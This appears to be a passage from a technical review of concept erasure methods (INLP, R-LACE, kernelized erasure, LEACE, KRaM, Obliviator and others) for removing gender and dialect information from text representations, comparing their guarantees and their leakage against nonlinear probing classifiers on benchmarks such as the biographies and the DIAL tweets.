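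Erasure reduced gender accuracy to chance but left three quarters of the TPR gap, the measure of fairness. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for professions first, INLP's disadvantage nearly disappeared (84.98% profession accuracy, against 85.09% for R-LACE), and neither method changed the gap by more than 0.01 from its starting value of 0.123. When they tried adversarial fine-tuning, the adversary ended below 55% on gender, but new attackers scored over 99%, and the gap did not shrink. They conclude that the connection between recovering gender and the TPR gap is "not clear cut", which agrees with Han and colleagues' earlier finding for race on the tweets.

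The word vectors were labeled by their position on the line from "she" to "he". The 7,500 furthest toward "he" counted as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest toward "she" as female-biased, so a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly at the start. R-LACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by deleting one direction, while INLP left it above chance even after deleting 20. The correlation with human similarity ratings barely changed, from 0.399 to 0.392.

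After R-LACE, two nonlinear classifiers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer, still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy. In the corresponding experiments, a small neural network reached 85.0% after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection. The set-ups differ too much to rank the three methods by these figures, but a nonlinear classifier can easily recover gender after any of them.

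### The same game in a nonlinear feature space

Kernelized erasure first gives each vector new features in which a curved boundary becomes flat. When two groups occupy opposite pairs of corners of the square (±1, ±1), the product of the two coordinates is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, so a linear classifier given this product as an extra feature separates them perfectly. The method then deletes that feature, and the classifier can no longer separate the groups.

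A kernel κ supplies such features implicitly. It measures the similarity of two vectors, and equals the dot product of their feature vectors:

$$\kappa(x,x')=\Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(x')$$

For vectors in the plane, the degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features, including the product of the coordinates, while the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*′‖²), corresponds to infinitely many. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the game can still run, because both the predictor and the deleted direction can be written as weighted sums of the training examples' features, so every step needs only kernel values. But the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, which rules out training sets of more than a few hundred.

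The Nyström approximation avoids this problem by replacing the full table of kernel values with a simpler, low-rank one. Each word is represented by a list of 1,024 numbers, Φ̃(*x*), and the dot products of these lists approximate the kernel. R-LACE then treats the lists as ordinary vectors and deletes one direction from them.

The result is a point in feature space, but later classifiers need a word vector of the usual kind. A neural network *f* with two hidden layers therefore learns to map each original vector to a new one, by minimising

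$$\lVert P\tilde\Phi(x)-\tilde\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2+\lVert(I-P)\tilde\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the features of the new vector match the erased features. The second penalises any component the new vector still has along the deleted direction.

### Protection that does not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test what they call the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the feature space of a kernel. The hypothesis is that there is one kernel for which erasing gender in its feature space hides gender from every nonlinear classifier. They tried five families of kernels and two mixtures of them on the word vectors. Before erasure, all the classifiers identified gender with over 99% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy afterwards, averaged over the settings of the erasing kernel.

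| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial attacker, fixed settings | Gaussian attacker, fixed settings | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
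| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

Erasure often worked against the attacker it was designed for but failed against almost all others, including attackers from the same kernel family with different settings. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units recovered gender 97% of the time whichever kernel was used for erasure, so the nonlinear kernels offered no more protection against it than the linear one.

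The averages in the second column also hide large failures. For the Gaussian kernel, the matching attacker scored 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at 0.15 and 89% at 0.2, and the matching attacker for one polynomial setting scored 93%. The game did succeed in the approximate feature space, where a linear classifier scored 50.59% after erasure, almost exactly the share of the larger class. The approximation of the kernel or the mapping back to word vectors must therefore have made gender recoverable again.

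With a Gaussian kernel, the mapping back cannot be exact. Every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself under this kernel, so every feature vector has length 1. Deleting a direction shortens any feature vector that extends along it, and no word vector maps to the shortened result, so the network *f* can only approximate the mapping. If two groups had exactly the same average features under a Gaussian kernel, their distributions would be identical and no attacker could tell them apart. An approximate match on 1,024 numbers does not guarantee this.

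The experiment is therefore evidence against the hypothesis but does not disprove it in general. None of the kernels tried supported it, and mixing them did not help. However, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted only one direction per kernel, and another kernel or a more exact mapping might do better. They describe protection against a varied set of nonlinear attackers as an open problem. The method preserved other information fairly well. On the biographies, a Gaussian kernel reduced profession accuracy from 76.93% to 74.19%, although they report no gender accuracy for that experiment.

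*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* developed a similar pair of methods at about the same time. Its linear method, SAL, removes the directions that covary most with the attribute, and its kernel version, kSAL, does the same in the kernel's feature space. After kSAL removed two directions, the accuracy of polynomial and Gaussian classifiers at predicting gender from word vectors fell to 50.2% or below, but the paper acknowledges that protection still depends on the kind of nonlinearity the kernel captures. The general reason, according to Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, is that both kernel methods stop linear classifiers inside one feature space, where an attacker can still look for nonlinear patterns.

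Later methods are designed to make the erased vectors statistically independent of the attribute, so that no further features can reveal it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps the orthogonal projection but trains it to match the groups' whole distributions, after a linear step that equalises their means. Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence. Simai and colleagues use a similar measure, and also train a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the erased one plus the gender label, so that the erased vector has to retain everything except gender. On biographies encoded with frozen BERT, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, with gender accuracy at about 56%, close to chance. At a similar level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 61% when it could use the profession labels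 and 56% when it could not. Simai and colleagues prove that no attacker can succeed if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vectors are fully independent of gender, but training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition.

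## What linear erasure guarantees, and what later tests on the tweets found

INLP, R-LACE and mean projection all aim for linear guardedness, in different ways. A representation linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the tweet. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that this holds if and only if every group has the same mean vector, or equivalently if every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute's labels. The result covers every nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

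One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing every score in a group with the group's average never raises a convex loss. If the groups have equal mean vectors, any linear score has the same average in each group, so this replacement turns the predictor into a constant that does at least as well. In the other direction, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to a constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the constant is not the best predictor.

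Many linear maps equalise the means. The LEACE method (for least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that changes the vectors least on average, in squared distance. Let μ be the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors and *c* their covariance with a dialect label of 0 or 1. For two groups and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c$$

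LEACE therefore shifts each tweet's vector along *c*, the direction between the two group means. The size of the shift depends on the vector's component along Σ⁻¹*c*, the regression direction that INLP would delete.

In the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), LEACE subtracts (4*x*₁ + *x*₂)/5 from both coordinates. This puts every point on the line 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0, as INLP's first round would. But LEACE moves the points along (1, 1), so both class means land on the origin, whereas INLP moves them at right angles to the line, which leaves the means apart. LEACE's mean squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

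The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. These will differ slightly on new tweets, so, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes, guardedness does not automatically carry over.

### Loss, accuracy and independence

Suppose half of the AAE tweets are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of the SAE tweets are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1), with equal numbers in each dialect. Both dialects have mean (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. Yet a rule that labels a tweet AAE whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1 gets three of the four points right, or 75%, and an attacker that multiplies the two coordinates gets all of them right.

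The 75% rule is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. The score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, where a positive value means AAE, puts three of the four points on the correct side. Each of the three scores 1 or −1 and has a logistic loss of 0.31. The AAE tweets at (−1, −1) score −3 and have a loss of 3.05. Accuracy counts this fourth point as a single error, however confident the mistake, but its large logistic loss raises the average to 1.00. Giving every tweet a probability of 50% has a lower loss, 0.69. A logistic regression trained on these points would therefore predict 50% for every tweet, and anyone who used it as the attacker would conclude that race was hidden.

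INLP instead aims to leave no linear classifier more accurate than guessing the more common label, a criterion the four points fail. If the two groups are equal in size and no threshold in any direction beats 50%, the two dialects have the same distribution along every direction, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem their full distributions are identical. The representation would then be independent of race, and no attacker of any kind could succeed. In practice, INLP checks only the classifiers it trains, which is why nonlinear attackers still succeed after it.

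The accuracy criterion can be too weak when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 30% of tweets are AAE and half of all tweets have some feature. Of the tweets with the feature, 40% are AAE, and of those without it, 20% are. SAE is the better guess in both cases, so no classifier using only this feature can exceed 70% accuracy, even though the feature carries information about dialect. The feature's mean also differs between the groups, so the data are not guarded under the loss criterion.

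### Why two sentiments are safer than four classes

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether a classifier's predictions can reveal an attribute that linear erasure has hidden. A sentiment classifier with a linear final layer labels a tweet "happy" or "sad" by comparing one linear score with a threshold. An attacker who sees only that label can guess one race for "happy" and the other for "sad", swap the two guesses, or always guess the same race. The first two strategies are threshold rules on the classifier's input vector, and the third is a constant. So if no threshold rule on the vectors predicts race, the sentiment predictions can't reveal it either. The formal proof covers a simplified family of classifiers that output only one of two fixed probabilities.

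The argument fails with more classes. A classifier for four topics computes four linear scores and picks the highest, so several flat boundaries divide the space. If the four points above each belonged to a different topic, the predicted topic would identify the point and therefore the dialect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that whenever regions of this kind determine the attribute, there is a multiclass linear model whose predictions reveal almost all of it, though training on an ordinary task may not produce that model.

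Even for two sentiments, the theorem requires more than LEACE provides. A sentiment classifier on the four points could predict "happy" whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1. It would label half of the AAE tweets happy and none of the SAE tweets, although the two groups' means are equal. *LEACE* lists statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, among the conditions equivalent to guardedness. The predictions in this example violate parity, so parity can hold only for the average scores.

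### When dialect and mood are correlated

The skewed versions of the benchmark create a further problem, because a classifier trained to detect an attribute can rely on main-task features that correlate with it, and INLP then damages those features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, even when the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates and the attribute's own features are enough to identify it perfectly. The proof assumes that the classifier maximises the margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples, and that the task features happen to separate the groups among those examples.

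An invented case with one race feature and one mood feature shows the mechanism.

| Tweets | Race feature | Mood feature | Position after INLP's first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Sad, AAE | 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| Sad, SAE | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Happy, SAE | −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

The race feature alone separates the dialects with a margin of 1. Giving both features equal weight widens the margin to √2 (about 1.41), so the classifier learns the direction (1, 1) and INLP deletes it. Happy AAE tweets and sad SAE tweets, the two most common combinations in the skewed training data, then have identical vectors. No later classifier can tell their moods apart, though the mood feature separated them perfectly before the deletion.

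Choosing a better direction does not remove the conflict entirely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, distinguishes guardedness over all the data from guardedness within each class of the main task. It proves that when a binary task and a binary attribute are associated, a representation cannot satisfy both and still keep a linear signal for the task. If AAE and SAE tweets have the same mean within each sentiment, the overall dialect means differ only because the dialects have different shares of happy and sad tweets. At the 0.8 ratio, they differ by 0.6 times the difference between the happy and sad means. This is zero only if happy and sad tweets have the same mean, which would leave sentiment linearly guarded as well. LEACE forces the overall dialect difference to zero, so on such data it must either erase the linear sentiment signal or leave dialect detectable among tweets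 of the same sentiment. INLP's refinement of training within one class at a time aims for guardedness within each class. If it succeeds on skewed tweets and the sentiment signal survives, that signal still partly predicts dialect over all the data.

The paper's experiments use images. On 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos, LEACE left leakage within task classes for all four image encoders tested. The gap between the overall attack and the within-class attack was larger when the two attributes were more strongly associated. The other dataset, CANDID-PTX, consists of chest X-rays, where the task is to predict a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker looking at all the vectors did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis,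 which would normally suggest that the tube was hidden. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis recovered most of the linear task performance LEACE had lost, and its within-class leakage was close to LEACE's. The same arithmetic applies to tweets, but these experiments don't show how large the effect is on DIAL.

### Nonlinear attacks on the tweets

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) tested R-LACE and the kernelized method on DIAL, which the original papers on those methods had not done. It also introduced KRaM, which trains a neural network to push apart tweets with the same dialect label while keeping the total volume of the vectors roughly constant, so that the two dialects spread into each other. The paper compared KRaM with FaRM, a related method from *Learning Fair Representations via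 Rate-Distortion Maximization*. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used the same vectors to test LEACE and its own distribution-matching projection, LEOPARD.

The data are 176,000 tweets, balanced in both dialect and sentiment, so guessing either label is right 50% of the time. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues name BERT as the encoder, but the later paper says the vectors came from DeepMoji, fine-tuned for sentiment. DeepMoji is more likely, because the vectors have 300 dimensions and the usual BERT model produces 768. Both tests used a small neural network as the attacker, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

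| Method | Race, 2023 test | Sentiment, 2023 test | Race, 2025 test | Sentiment, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 87.7 | 75.5 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| LEACE | – | – | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| R-LACE | 82.1 | 75.5 | – | – |
| Kernelized erasure | 80.1 | 75.0 | – | – |
| INLP | 69.5 | 75.1 | – | – |
| FaRM | 54.2 | 74.8 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 54.0 | 72.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEOPARD after a LEACE step, 15 dimensions kept | – | – | 57.2 | 70.2 |

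LEACE removes the linear signal completely on its fitting data, yet the network's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by only 3.5 points, because it could get most of the same information from nonlinear patterns. Kernelized erasure did little better than R-LACE, as expected, since it doesn't protect against attackers that use other kernels. INLP hid more dialect information than either, perhaps because it deletes many more dimensions.

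LEOPARD's results at different settings support that explanation. Without the LEACE step, race accuracy was still 84.8% when the projection kept 200 of the 300 dimensions, and 70.2% when it kept 50. It fell to 56.8% only when the projection kept just 15 dimensions, and by then sentiment accuracy had fallen to 67.4%. FaRM and KRaM, which can transform the space nonlinearly, brought race accuracy closer to chance while losing only 1 to 3 points of sentiment accuracy. A method can easily achieve low leakage by destroying the representation. In the 2023 paper, the competing method CCL brought race accuracy down to 52.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 50.7%, no better than guessing.

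Fairness improved even where leakage hardly changed. After LEACE, the difference between the two dialects' rates of happy predictions fell from about 13 percentage points to 8.5. (The paper adds the differences for both sentiments, which doubles these figures.) Han and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between leakage and fairness with adversarial training. KRaM reduced the difference in rates to about 2 points and the TPR gap from 0.150 to 0.066.

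### Methods that aim for independence

Akbari and colleagues tested older methods on BERT vectors with a range of nonlinear attackers and scored each method by the most successful attacker. Race was easier to recover than in the 2023 and 2025 results. With BERT frozen, the attacker's accuracy against the best of the older methods was 12 points above the share of the larger group on the mention task and 9 points above it on sentiment. With BERT fine-tuned and the task labels available, the gaps were 12 and 13 points. Both the encoder and the attackers had changed, so either could explain the difference from the 2023 and 2025 results. Simai and colleagues warn that the small network commonly used as an attacker in earlier papers can underestimate leakage.

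Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared strengths of all the correlations between functions of the vectors and functions of the labels. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. In each round, an encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and race while keeping it high between its output and the original vectors. A second step finds functions of the output that align with the information to keep and have no covariance with race, and passes their values to the next encoder.

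This procedure brought the accuracy of predicting race close to chance on both DIAL tasks. It lowered accuracy on sentiment and mention prediction only slightly when it could use the labels for those tasks, and more noticeably when it could not. In a separate test on DeepMoji vectors, the loss of accuracy grew as the pairing of dialect with sentiment became more skewed.

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single training objective. It is the sum of their decoder's reconstruction error and a multiple of the HSIC between the dialect label and the erased vector of 512 numbers. The decoder also receives the dialect label. The method needs no sentiment labels.

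They tested frozen BERT vectors on two versions of DIAL. In the mention version, both labels are evenly split. In the sentiment version, 63.1% of the tweets are SAE and 54.6% are happy. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three kinds of classifier in predicting race and the main-task label after erasure.

| Classifier | Race, mention version | Mention | Race, sentiment version | Sentiment |
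|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the larger class | 50.1 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 54.6 |
| Four-layer neural network | 52.9 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 56.0 | 70.7 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.3 | 70.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 |

On the mention version, the simplest attacker, which copies the labels of the most similar tweets, recovered the most information about dialect. Testing with only a single neural network would have missed over half of the measured leakage. On the sentiment version, no attacker beat guessing by more than one percentage point, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because the groups are unequal in size. As long as SAE is the better guess for every vector, accuracy can stay at 63.1% even if some vectors make AAE considerably more likely than others.

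Simai and colleagues therefore also tested independence directly. They computed the HSIC between the erased vectors and the labels on held-out tweets, then compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, of which about one should fail by chance even if the vectors and labels were independent. The original BERT vectors failed in all 20, even with 1,000 tweets per sample. After erasure, none failed at that size, but with 5,000 tweets per sample, 13 of the 20 failed on the mention version and 10 on the sentiment version. So some information about dialect survived in both versions, including the one where the attackers had barely beaten guessing.
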